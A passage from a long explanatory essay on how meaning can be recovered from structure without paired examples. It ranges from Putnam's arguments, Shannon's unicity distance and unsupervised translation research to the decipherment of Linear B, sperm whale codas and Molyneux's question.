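An obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", since we can also reinterpret "cause" to make that sentence true. Lewis thought this confused a constraint with a description of it. On his view, a correct interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, so "cat" must refer to what actually causes us to use the word, and reinterpreting "cause" doesn't change what that is.

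Lewis prefers a constraint on what words refer to. Some groups of things, such as silver objects, share a real similarity, while others are arbitrary. Lewis can refer to an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but it is a worse candidate for the meaning of an ordinary word than a sparrow is. This constraint rules out most of the perverse interpretations. It also requires a reader to have some idea of which contents are likely before she starts matching structures.

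### Whether a rock runs every program

In 1988 Putnam made a similar argument about computation, which Chalmers (1996) sets out and replies to in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A simple one alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sitting on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07 can be described as doing the same. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. If we label all its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B", the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would. But there are 128 ways to label seven minutes with As and Bs, so the rock has also gone through 127 other sequences.

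Chalmers replied that a machine's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee that the rock would still have gone on to a state labelled B if someone had kicked it at 12:03. If the machine has a state C that it never entered during those seven minutes, the rock must also have a state that would have behaved as C does to implement the machine.

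Chalmers then found a way for Putnam's argument to meet these requirements. An object runs every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. If the object also records its inputs, it runs every automaton that would give the same outputs in response to them. Chalmers therefore proposed describing minds with automata whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. Very few objects would meet these conditions for a complicated automaton.

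In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the states an automaton goes through on one particular run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, but it matters to anyone who thinks a mind depends only on the states that actually occur. It is less of a problem for a reader, who can test a pairing on new cases. Putnam's labels on the rock do not predict what it will do at 12:08, because he made them up to fit what had already happened.

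Even if she identifies the right automaton, she may not know what its states are about. A and B might stand for high and low tide, or for day and night.

### Four signals for the wind

A small example shows which facts do narrow down a code. Suppose a sealed weather station in England records the wind direction and sends one of four signals, P, Q, R and S. Someone who receives the signals knows they stand for north, east, south and west, but not which is which, so there are 24 possible codes.

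She notices that P is followed only by Q, S or another P, and that R also changes only to Q or S. She assumes that the wind moves between neighbouring directions without skipping any, so P and R must be opposite each other, as must Q and S. That leaves eight possible codes. She finds that R is the most common signal. If she knows that west winds are the most common at the station and that the other three directions are equally common, R must mean west and P must mean east. The signals usually change in the order R, S, P, Q. If she knows that the wind there usually turns clockwise, S must be north and Q must be south.

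| What she knows, adding one fact at a time | Codes left | What she could still change |
|---|---|---|
| The signals stand for the four directions | 24 | Any of the directions |
| Which signals are neighbours | 8 | She could turn the compass by quarter turns or flip it over |
| West is the commonest direction | 2 | She could swap north and south |
| The wind usually turns clockwise | 1 | Nothing |

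Each change in the last column is a symmetry because it preserves everything in the rows so far. The ring of neighbours has eight symmetries, including the one that moves nothing, so eight codes fit. The code is identifiable once the symmetry that moves nothing is the only one left. She could also learn the facts in a different order. If she had learned about the clockwise turns before she knew which direction was most common, she would have had four codes left, one for each rotation of the compass.

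She could also have used paired examples. She would have learned as much from seeing the vane point west while the station sent R as from the fact about west winds, and seeing the vane point north during S would have let her work out the rest of the code.

The calculation works only if she already knows that the signals are about wind directions. Newman described four people who each know exactly two of the others. They form the same ring, so she can't tell from the pattern of neighbours whether the signals stand for directions or people.

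The number of readings needed also depends on how much the frequencies differ. If the wind blows from the west 40 percent of the time and from each of the other three directions 20 percent, somewhat over a hundred independent readings will usually show which signal means west. If it blows from the west 26 percent of the time and from each of the others a little under 25 percent, tens of thousands will be needed.

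### How much text a cipher needs

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much data a codebreaker needs. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter with another and uses the same replacements throughout. The key is the list of replacements. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so if they are equally likely, picking out the right one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of information.

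This information can come from the regularities of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In ordinary English each carries only about 1.5 bits, because readers can often guess the next letter. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is called redundancy. Shannon's unicity distance is the length of text at which one key should remain:

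unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per letter = 88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

To see why, suppose that decrypting a message with a wrong key gives a random string of letters. The chance that a random string of *N* letters looks like English is about 2 to the power −3.2*N*. With ten letters, about 10¹⁷ wrong keys would still give plausible English, though many of these keys differ only in how they treat letters that the message doesn't contain. With 28 letters, we should expect fewer than one such key.

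This explains why the one-time pad in the first section is unbreakable. Its key adds 4.7 bits of uncertainty for every letter of the message, while the redundancy of English removes only 3.2, so the codebreaker's uncertainty about the key keeps growing. She would also fail if the original message were a random string of letters, because without redundancy every key would be equally plausible. Not knowing the language, however, may make her task only slightly harder. With good statistics for a thousand languages with similar alphabets and redundancy, she would need about 10 more bits, or three more letters, to pick out the right one.

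The formula can be misleading when a code has an exact symmetry. Shannon later estimated that single-letter frequencies alone reduce the information per letter from 4.7 to about 4.14 bits. That redundancy of 0.56 bits would give a unicity distance of about 160 letters. But if two letters are equally common, frequency can't be used to distinguish them, however long the text is. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that every wrong key produces random text.

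### Letters in an unknown font

Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, tested whether a neural network could learn to read pictures of handwriting without any labels. This is harder than ordinary codebreaking, where the codebreaker can normally tell when a symbol repeats, because two people may write the same letter differently.

Pickett and colleagues took text from the English Wikipedia, removed the spaces and punctuation, and replaced each letter with a randomly chosen handwritten example of it. They also scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, so that their network, which they called an encoder, could not rely on how shapes usually look. The encoder received about two million pictures in order and had 26 possible outputs, one for each letter. They did not label the pictures, but they gave the encoder a table of how often each letter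 follows any given letter in English. For example, about 14 percent of the letters that come after *t* are *h*.

Training worked as follows:

1. The encoder looks at a picture and gives a probability for each of the 26 letters.
2. The table turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next letter.
3. The encoder looks at the next picture and gives its probabilities for that one.
4. Training changes the encoder so that its reading of the second picture agrees with the prediction, and agrees with it better than its readings of other pictures do.

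On handwritten letters it had not seen before, the best encoder was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for guessing. The same network trained with labels did hardly any better. Another version replaced the letters with photographs, such as apples for *a*, beds for *f* and buses for *n*. The encoder got 23 to 24 percent of these right, while the network trained with labels got 33 percent. So photographs were hard for this small network even with labels, but labels helped more than they had with handwriting.

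The method failed when the encoder had only the frequencies of single letters, with an accuracy on handwriting of between 4 and 5 percent. One reason is that *h* and *l* are almost equally common in the Wikipedia text, so swapping them would barely change the frequencies. Letter pairs distinguish the two, since *h* follows *t* much more often than *l* does. A more basic problem is that the encoder has to work out which pictures show the same letter, but it could match the frequencies by sorting pictures into groups of the right sizes, whatever the pictures showed. A table of pairs makes this harder, because the groups also have to follow one another with the right frequencies.

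The table connects the pictures to the alphabet. It contains the names of the letters and facts about how English uses them, so the encoder relies on structure and not on inspection alone. Pickett and colleagues made the table from Wikipedia too, and they did not test pictures that spelled out text from elsewhere or in another language.

Finding the right code was also difficult. Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters, so the researchers trained 64 encoders from different random starting settings. They then kept the one whose predictions agreed best with its readings, a choice that did not require labels.

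*From Caesar Cipher to Unsupervised Learning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2019) compares the general approach to breaking a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. A codebreaker tries all 25 shifts and keeps the one that gives the usual English letter frequencies. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2015) points out that a reader can reproduce the right statistics and still be wrong, although a perfect reader will always reproduce them. The paper's method solved substitution ciphers when the two texts had the same statistics, but failed to match English words with Spanish ones when the texts were different books in the two languages.

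In another test, Sutskever and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits whose order followed a disguised version of *The Origin of Species*. Matching the statistics alone did not make the network accurate. Adding four labelled digits reduced the error to 4.7 percent, but with only two it was 72 percent. A few labelled examples can therefore make a large difference when a network learns mostly from statistical structure.

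### Recovering hidden variables

The encoder was set up to find 26 letters, but scientists often have to discover what the hidden quantities are. Suppose a researcher records signals from a listener's brain that depend on a sound's loudness and pitch, and she wants to separate the two quantities without knowing anything about the sounds. Independent component analysis is a family of methods for doing this, based on the assumption that the hidden quantities vary independently.

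Independence alone is not enough. Let *x* be loudness and *y* be pitch, measured so that each follows the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define two mixtures:

*u* = (*x* + *y*) ÷ √2 and *v* = (*x* − *y*) ÷ √2

The researcher could explain her recordings just as well by saying that the brain responds to *u*, which is high for loud, high-pitched sounds, and *v*, which is high for loud, low-pitched ones. Like loudness and pitch, *u* and *v* are independent and follow the same bell curve. Switching to them rotates the axes, which is a symmetry of her data.

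Other distributions can remove this symmetry. If loudness and pitch each vary evenly between −1 and 1, then *u* is near its maximum only when both are near 1, which puts *v* near zero. So *u* and *v* are not independent, and she can reject them. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the signals are weighted sums of the hidden variables, and at most one variable follows a bell curve, then independence is enough to separate them. She still would not know their order, their scale or which direction was positive.

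This result fails if the signals can depend on the hidden variables in any smooth way. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that in that case there are always many other solutions. For example, the researcher could stretch the scale of each variable until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes as before, and then undo the stretching. This gives two new independent variables with the original distributions, each of which mixes loudness with pitch.

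Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result for modern neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). If the hidden variables are independent and nothing more is assumed, infinitely many other sets of variables, each thoroughly mixing the hidden ones, explain the unlabelled data equally well. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the method. They found no reliable way to choose the good models without labels.

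More information about the source can make the variables recoverable. Suppose loudness changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one moment to the next, while pitch changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The false variables *u* and *v* are independent at any one moment, but *u* now has a correlation of 0.4 with *v* at the next moment. The researcher can therefore reject them if she assumes that the true variables do not affect each other over time. In 2016 and 2017 Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that, under certain conditions, changes over time can be used to separate hidden variables even in complicated mixtures. In 2019 Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner extended this to other observed information, such as which task a person is doing, provided that it affects the hidden variables in sufficiently varied ways.

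Even when these methods work, they do not show what each variable represents. The researcher might learn that one variable changes slowly and the other quickly, but she would need to know something about sounds, or have a paired example, to say that the slow one was loudness.

### Translating without paired texts

Meaningful sentences have far more structure than two hidden variables. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when a translator could learn a language without any paired texts, even if its speakers talk about different things from us. They define a correct translation as the one an imaginary mermaid fluent in both languages would give. They assume that her translations are among the candidates, and that different texts always have different translations.

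The learner has texts in the unknown language and a way to estimate how plausible any English text is, such as a language model. She chooses the candidate code that makes the translations most plausible overall. Suppose a code wrongly translates "reef" as "ocean basin". A paragraph about someone coming back from the basin may sound fine, but if the next paragraph mentions lots of sea turtles there, the translation becomes less plausible, because turtles do not live deep in the ocean. To be chosen, a wrong code would have to produce plausible translations across a large number of texts.

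Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simplified kinds of language. In the first, each sentence relates one thing to another, such as an animal to what it eats. Their example has three Welsh sentences and four English ones about what sharks, salmon and herring eat. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is about sharks eating sharks, so *siarc* probably means "shark". The reader can then use what eats what to work out that *eog* means "salmon" and *bennog* means "herring".

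This language has reusable parts, as Fodor believed our thoughts do, so far fewer codes are possible. With 9 animal words in the unknown language and 10 in English, there are 3,628,800 ways to match each unknown word with a different English one. If every ordered pair of animals instead had its own unrelated signal, there would be more than 10¹⁴⁰ ways to match the signals.

Let *n* be the number of things the English sentences can mention and *r* the number mentioned in the unknown language. Let *d* be the average number of relations that each thing has in English, *m* the number of sentences the learner has seen, and *α* the agreement between the two languages about what is related to what, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent, the error is no more than a constant times

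log *n* ÷ (*α*²*d*) + (1 ÷ *α*) × √(*r* log *n* ÷ *m*)

More sentences reduce the second term but not the first, so even with unlimited data, the learner may confuse things that have the same pattern of relations. Richer languages help because things with many relations are less likely to be interchangeable. Halving the agreement between the languages makes the first term four times as large, so the learner needs four times as many relations per thing to compensate. The researchers also tested this model on small artificial languages, and richer ones were easier to translate, as the theory predicts.

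In the second kind of language, texts need not have any grammar, but a fraction *α* of possible English texts are nonsense that no correct translation would produce. Suppose that a wrong code mistranslates one text in ten, and that a tenth of its mistakes are nonsense. The learner then catches it about once in every hundred texts. The more codes there are, the more texts she needs to catch all the bad ones. If *K* is the number of candidate codes, the error is at most about

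ln *K* ÷ (*α* × number of different texts)

leaving out a constant factor. For example, if it takes 1,000 bits to specify a code and one text in ten is nonsense, she would need about 69,000 texts to bring the error down to 10 percent. If the unknown language had only 5,000 possible texts, the formula would guarantee nothing, however long she listened. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some sets of codes no method could do much better. As with Shannon's formula, *ln K* measures how much she has to learn about the code, while the nonsense plays the part of redundancy.

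These proofs show that the texts contain enough information to fix the code, but not that a computer could find it in a reasonable time. They also don't settle Quine's question about rabbits. A language model would give "A rabbit ran past" a higher probability than "A rabbit stage ran past" because English speakers rarely talk about rabbit stages, but Quine could reply that this is a fact about English speakers. Goldwasser and colleagues raise a similar puzzle, in which two beings talk through an inaccurate translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

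*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies the problem for signals that artificial agents develop among themselves. If researchers know what the agents were signalling about, they can check a translation against that knowledge afterwards.

### What a reader needs for the method to work

In all of these examples, the successful reader knows something about the contents beforehand. She also assumes that a particular relation among the signs corresponds to a particular relation among the contents. For the weather station, she assumes that one signal following another corresponds to the wind moving to a neighbouring direction. Without such an assumption, she faces Newman's objection, because she can always make up a relation that fits.

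The relations must also be uneven enough to distinguish the contents, and the code must be simple relative to the amount of data. A substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, but this number is manageable because each key applies to the whole message. The code for Dennett's randomly numbered light bulbs, by contrast, needs a separate entry for every pattern.

Finally, the assumptions must be true. Suppose the weather station was in New Zealand but the person receiving the signals thought it was in England. West winds are common in much of New Zealand too, but the wind often turns anticlockwise as a weather front passes. She would still end up with a single code, but it would have north and south swapped, and she could not detect the mistake from the signals.

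## Scripts, foreign languages and animal calls read without a dictionary

Scholars have learned to read some of the ancient scripts that archaeologists have dug up and failed with others. Their work shows how far outsiders can get with real conventional signs without the code. They usually have to find out both which sounds the marks stand for and what the words mean, and they can succeed at one without the other. For example, scholars can pronounce the texts of the Etruscans, who lived in Italy before Rome dominated it, because they used a modified Greek alphabet. But no known language is close enough to Etruscan to explain most of the words.

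### How Ventris read Linear B

In 1900 the English archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up clay tablets at Knossos, on Crete, in a script he called Linear B. Nobody knew its sounds or its language. Evans was sure the language was not Greek, and most scholars agreed. Michael Ventris, an English architect who at fourteen had heard Evans lecture, deciphered the script in 1952. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) follows his progress, including his mistakes, through the working notes he sent to other scholars.

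Before anyone could count the signs of Linear B, someone had to decide which marks were different signs and which were the same sign in different handwriting. The network that read handwritten letters in the previous section had the same problem. The American scholar Emmett Bennett sorted the signs while working on tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, and Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) calls this probably the most overlooked achievement in popular accounts. There were just under 90 signs. Alphabets rarely have more than about 32 letters, and scripts with a sign for each word need thousands, but a script with a sign for each syllable can manage with 50 to 100. Linear B was therefore probably a syllabary, a conclusion that depended on knowing how other scripts work as well as on counting the signs on the tablets.

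The tablets also contained numerals and small pictures of men, women, horses and pots, so they were clearly lists, even though nobody could pronounce a word of them. Some lists ended with a number equal to the sum of the numbers above it, so the word in front of that number had to mean "total". Scholars worked out this meaning from the structure of the lists because they already knew how addition works.

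Alice Kober, an American classicist, noticed that the word for "total" had one form in lists of men and another in lists of women, which suggested that the language had grammatical gender. She also found groups of words that began the same way but had different endings. With the numbers that scholars now use for the signs, one such group is:

- 08-73-30-12
- 08-73-30-41-36
- 08-73-30-41-57

In a syllabary, for example, the Italian words *buono* and *buona*, the masculine and feminine forms of "good", would be written *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. Their last signs would look unrelated, but both would stand for syllables beginning with *n*. Signs 12 and 41 probably share a consonant in the same way, assuming that the endings change as they do in Italian or Latin. The same reasoning would fail for Japanese, which adds separate particles to complete words.

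Ventris looked for more links of this kind. If masculine words all end in one vowel and feminine words in another, the last signs of the masculine words share a vowel. Scribes' corrections helped too, because people tend to confuse syllables that sound alike. He arranged the signs in a grid, with one consonant per row and one vowel per column. Here are nine signs from his grid of February 1952. The brackets give their sounds, which he didn't yet know.

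| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 7 | 41 (*si*) | 12 (*so*) | 31 (*sa*) |
| Row 8 | 30 (*ni*) | 52 (*no*) | 06 (*na*) |
| Row 9 | 73 (*mi*) | 15 (*mo*) | 80 (*ma*) |

The grid was highly symmetric. Even if Ventris had known which five vowels and fifteen consonants to expect, he could have assigned them to the five columns and fifteen rows in about 157 trillion ways. But identifying a single sign would give him the consonant of its whole row and the vowel of its whole column.

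In June 1952 he guessed the sounds of some signs. Sign 08 began so many words that it was probably a plain vowel, and he took it to be *a*. Signs 06 and 37 looked like the signs for *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus, which scholars could already read. Sign 30 was in the same row as 06 and the same column as 37, so it had to be *ni*.

He also guessed that Kober's groups were place names and adjectives made from them, like "Athens" and "Athenian". They appeared repeatedly in lists of different goods, often in a fixed order, as town names did in accounts from Ugarit, an ancient city in Syria. Some Cretan towns might have kept their names into later times. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, and a syllabary would have to spell "Amnisos" something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Only one suitable word on the tablets, 08-73-30-12, had *a* and *ni* in the right places.

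If this was Amnisos, sign 12 was *so*, and every sign in column 2 ended in *o*. Sign 52 was in that column and in the same row as *ni*, so it was *no*. Sign 70 was also in column 2, so another common name, 70-52-12, could be read as *?o-no-so*. This was almost certainly *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. Ventris had built the grid before he made these guesses, so he could not have adjusted it to produce the second name.

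### Recognising Greek and testing the result

Ventris had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, but when he applied his new sound values to other words, he kept finding Greek. The word for "total" came out as *to-so* or *to-sa*, close to the Greek for "so much". Two words that scholars had already taken to mean "boy" and "girl", because they appeared beside lists of women, came out as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, which fitted early forms of the Greek words. Chadwick points out that meanings worked out from the layout of the tablets are a check on the sound values, because they don't depend on those values.

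Evans could have found this decades earlier. One of his tablets showed horses' heads, some of them smaller and without manes. The word beside the smaller heads read *po-lo* with the Cypriot values, and the Greek for "foal" is *polos*. He rejected the reading because he was sure the language wasn't Greek.

Ventris called his own Greek theory "a frivolous digression" and expected it to lead to absurdities. It was soon tested on a tablet that he had not used. Carl Blegen, who was excavating Pylos, had found it in 1952, but nobody examined it closely until the following spring. When Blegen applied Ventris's values, the word that went with a picture of a three-legged pot and the numeral 2 read *ti-ri-po-de*, the Greek for "two tripods". Other words described smaller vessels by their handles:

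| Word on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-handled | A vessel with four handles |
| *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-handled | A vessel with three handles |
| *a-no-we* | without handles | A vessel with no handles |

Critics reasonably objected to Ventris's spelling rules, under which scribes left out the last consonant of many words and did not distinguish *l* from *r*, so a single spelling could stand for several Greek words. The French linguist Pierre Chantraine complained that this made it too easy to find Greek, although he accepted that the solution was on the right lines. The pictures of pots resolve much of this objection because they limited which Greek words would make sense. Some problems remained, such as the tablet's use of a form for two vessels beside the numeral 1, which Chadwick puts down to a scribe's mistake.

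Others had used similar evidence and got it wrong. The German scholar Ernst Sittig compared how often signs occurred in Linear B and in Cypriot inscriptions that were not in Greek, assuming that the two languages were related. He considered his readings of fourteen signs certain, but only three were right. In Bulgaria, Vladimir Georgiev read one phrase as "to the great grandmother-eagle". Chadwick translates it as "in the month of Karaerios", and the two readings do not give any sign the same sound.

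### Bilingual texts, Linear A and the Indus signs

The Rosetta Stone has the same decree in Egyptian and Greek, which gave scholars paired examples. They first had to work out which parts of the two texts matched. Royal names were a good place to start, because Egyptian scribes drew a ring around them and names sound similar in both languages. Jean-François Champollion then used Coptic, a later form of Egyptian, to understand many of the other words.

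Adkins (2026), in *Cracking the code*, says that every ancient language deciphered so far had an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative. Linear B fits this because its language was an early form of Greek. The decipherment depended on that link to Greek, but Ventris did not know about it when he built his grid.

Evans also found tablets in an older script, Linear A, which nobody has deciphered. It shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess how some of its words sounded. The word *ku-ro* comes before sums, so it probably means "total". But scholars have not recognised the language. About 1,400 inscriptions survive (Proto Thema's *“Rosetta Stone” of the internet could help researchers finally solve puzzle* (2021)). They contain only about 7,500 characters in total, according to a version of Adkins's article on the technology site Stuff.

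That is far more than the roughly 28 letters that Shannon's formula requires for a simple cipher in English. But the formula assumes that the codebreaker has good statistics for the language of the message, which nobody has for Linear A. Elizabeth Barber, who worked out in 1974 how much text a provable decipherment needs, says in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* that there is still too little text if the language is unrelated to any we know. There would also be too little if it resembled Semitic languages, which spread the parts of a word across its consonants and vowels. In Arabic, for example, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kutiba* means "it was written". A syllabary would spell them *ka-ta-ba* and *ku-ti-ba*, which hides their three shared consonants.

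People still announce decipherments of Linear A. Janke (2025), in *Are the Minoan Linear A PK Za 4–PK Za 18 libation invocations*, reads a group of religious texts as an early form of Greek, while Adkins discusses a claim from June 2026 that the language is Semitic. Neither reading has been confirmed by a tablet that pictures the pots it names, as the decipherment of Linear B was.

The Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, left about 4,000 short inscriptions, mostly on small objects such as seals and pottery (Euronews (2025)). Most have only about five signs, which makes it hard to find word groups like Kober's. Scholars have connected the script with Dravidian, Indo-Aryan and other languages, but in 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs do not record a language. In 2025 the chief minister of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars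 for a decipherment. BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians* reports that the computer scientist Rajesh Rao already hears from engineers, retirees and tax officers who are convinced they have deciphered it.

Loose rules make it easy to produce a false decipherment. Suppose one spelling in ten matches a real word in the proposed language by chance. If the rules allow only one way to read each group of signs, the chance of finding words for five groups in a row is 1 in 100,000. If they allow ten unrelated ways to read each group, the chance rises to about 1 in 9. A convincing decipherment therefore needs rules that its author fixed in advance and that other people can apply to a new text with sensible results. The decipherment is more convincing still if something other than the text, such as a picture or a sum, shows what the text should mean.

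Scholars have made more progress with Linear Elamite, a script from Iran about 4,000 years old. The French archaeologist François Desset and his colleagues published a proposed decipherment in 2022. Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026) discusses a recent report that compares him to Champollion. Desset started by matching the names of kings on silver vessels with names in cuneiform, which scholars could already read. Scholars also knew some Elamite from other cuneiform texts, which helped him with the words as well as the sounds.

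### Decipherment and translation by computer

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, tested whether a computer could match words in a lost language with their cognates, words in a related language that come from the same ancestor. Without being given any matching pairs, their program learned which characters tended to correspond, used this to improve its list of matching words, and then used the better list to refine the character correspondences. On Ugaritic, which is related to Hebrew, it was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier program. On Linear B, it correctly translated 67.3 percent of the cognates.

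The result is impressive, but the program started with more information than Ventris had. The researchers had already chosen Greek as the related language, and other people had sorted the signs and separated the words. They could measure the program's accuracy only because Linear B had been deciphered. In 2021 Luo, Barzilay and colleagues published a method that could handle texts without clear word divisions and estimate which known language was closest. They tried it on Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, and found no close relationship with Basque. Štula and Ivanda (2024) review computational work on other Mediterranean scripts, including Linear A, which is still undeciphered.

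Modern languages allow a different approach, because there is so much text. A computer can give each word a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that it tends to occur with. "Cat" and "dog" get similar lists, while "cat" and "tax" do not. If the words of two languages have roughly the same pattern of similarities, a program might be able to rotate one set of embeddings until it lines up with the other. Earlier researchers had used 5,000 known word pairs to find the rotation. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found a way to do it with none:

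1. One network rotates the embeddings of the first language, while a second network tries to tell them apart from those of the other language.
2. The first network adjusts the rotation until the second finds it hard to tell which language a word comes from.
3. The program takes the words that now match best as a trial dictionary.
4. It uses this dictionary to calculate a better rotation, and can repeat the process.

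This method matched or beat methods that used a dictionary for several pairs of languages. It chose the right Spanish translation for about four in five English words, but the right Chinese translation for only about one in three.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the method got less than 1 percent of words right when English was paired with Finnish, Estonian or Greek. It also did much worse when the texts in the two languages were about different subjects. Starting the program with words spelled the same in both languages, such as names, again helped a lot, raising its accuracy on those three pairs to roughly 30 to 40 percent. The researchers also drew a network for each language that linked every word to its closest neighbours. The more alike the two networks were, the better the translations, as we should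 expect if the method depends on shared structure.

Later methods were more reliable. *LNMap* (2020) calls the one by Mikel Artetxe and colleagues by far the most robust of those that used no dictionary. That method makes a first dictionary by comparing how similar each word is to all the others, without needing to know which words those are. *LNMap* tries to align languages whose patterns match less closely. *RAPO* (2022) still names the first dictionary as the main challenge for methods of this kind.

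Large language models now translate much better than these programs, but their success does not show that translation is possible without paired examples. In 2023 Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training text of Google's PaLM, although nobody had put them there on purpose.

### Sperm whale calls

We have no related language or old translations for animal calls, but sometimes we can see what the calls are about. People who watched vervet monkeys, for example, could pair each alarm call with a predator. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recordings of the calls when no predator was there. The monkeys tended to run into trees when they heard the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. This showed that the calls alone could prompt these responses, but it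 does not settle whether the eagle call means "eagle" or "look up".

Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas when they socialise. They live in family groups led by females, and the groups belong to larger clans with their own dialects. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed about 8,700 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean and described them by rhythm, tempo, small changes of speed and extra clicks. These features can combine in different ways, so they allow many more codas than researchers had previously listed. The whales also matched each other's small changes of speed, which suggests that they notice them.

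The clicks also differ in sound. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) describes patterns in their frequencies that resemble vowels and diphthongs, and proposes a network that processes rhythm and frequency separately before combining them. Whether a coda identifies the whale that makes it depends on the kind of coda and on which whales are compared. One common coda, with two slow clicks and three quick ones, did not reliably distinguish whales in the same family group. The frequencies are harder to interpret than the rhythm because a click sounds different when the whale is facing another way.

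Other researchers are looking for patterns in whole exchanges. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026) uses 1,952 codas to test whether the last two codas predict the next one better than the last one alone. If they do, the order of codas matters over more than one step. But music and the weather station's signals also have patterns of this kind, so a positive result would not show that codas work like sentences.

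Researchers have nothing for codas like the sums and pictures on the tablets. They know which clan a coda comes from, and sometimes which whale made it and what the group was doing, but they have no list of things whales talk about, or even good evidence that codas name things at all. Codas might mainly show who is present and help whales stay together, which would matter to the whales but leave little to translate. The theory by Goldwasser and colleagues in the previous section could help only if whales say things we could express in English and there are enough recordings.

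A computer that produces convincing codas would not solve this problem, just as a program that wrote convincing Linear A would not show us what Linear A means. But it could help researchers test a translation. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain coda calls whales back to the surface. She could write down what she expects nearby whales to do, then play them that coda and others that differ from it only slightly. The people recording the whales' behaviour should not know which coda she played. If whales came up after the coda but not after the others, and other researchers found the same with different whales, she would have good evidence that it calls whales to the surface. She would still have to find out whether it means "come up", "I am here" or "the calf is alone".

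## Experiments on whether sensations reveal what they are of

People who can see and touch often use both senses on the same object. They see a cup, reach for it and feel its shape. By adulthood, they can't tell whether they had to learn what round things look like or would have known anyway. To find out, researchers need someone who knows shapes through one sense and has never used the other.

### Molyneux's question

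One such person is the man in a question William Molyneux sent to Locke in 1688. He was born blind, knows cubes and spheres by touch, and then gains his sight. Molyneux asked whether he could tell which is which just by looking. Molyneux and Locke thought he couldn't, and so did Berkeley, who held that we learn what the looks of things signify. Leibniz thought the man could work it out if he knew that one object was a cube and the other a sphere, because a cube has eight corners and a sphere has none.

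If the answer to Molyneux's question is yes, a newly sighted man can learn something about a shape from his visual sensation of it, without any examples of looks paired with felt shapes. Otherwise, he has to learn what the look of a cube stands for, much as he would a foreign word. Schwenkler (2015), in *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, agrees with the psychologist Nicholas Altieri that being born with the concept of a cube would not be enough for a yes. The man's senses would also have to share a code from birth, or translate automatically into one.

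Leibniz's yes is of a different kind, because the man reaches his answer by reasoning. In *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, Clarke (2016) explains that the standard reading of the question rules out such reasoning, since philosophers want to know whether seen and felt shapes have the same spatial structure in experience. But someone who counted corners would still have read a sensation from its structure, without paired examples, as the guest did with the calendar.

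### Patients who gained their sight

In rich countries, doctors usually treat curable blindness in infancy, so few people can take Molyneux's test. Project Prakash finds and treats blind children in India. In 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported tests on five of its patients, aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark, and two could tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could make out shapes.

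The researchers used 20 pairs of shapes from a children's building set. The patient saw or felt one shape, then had to pick it out when the researchers presented it again with its partner. All five patients took the tests within two days of surgery on their first eye.

| First shape | Choice between two shapes | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | Felt | 98% |
| Seen | Seen | 92% |
| Felt | Seen | 58% |

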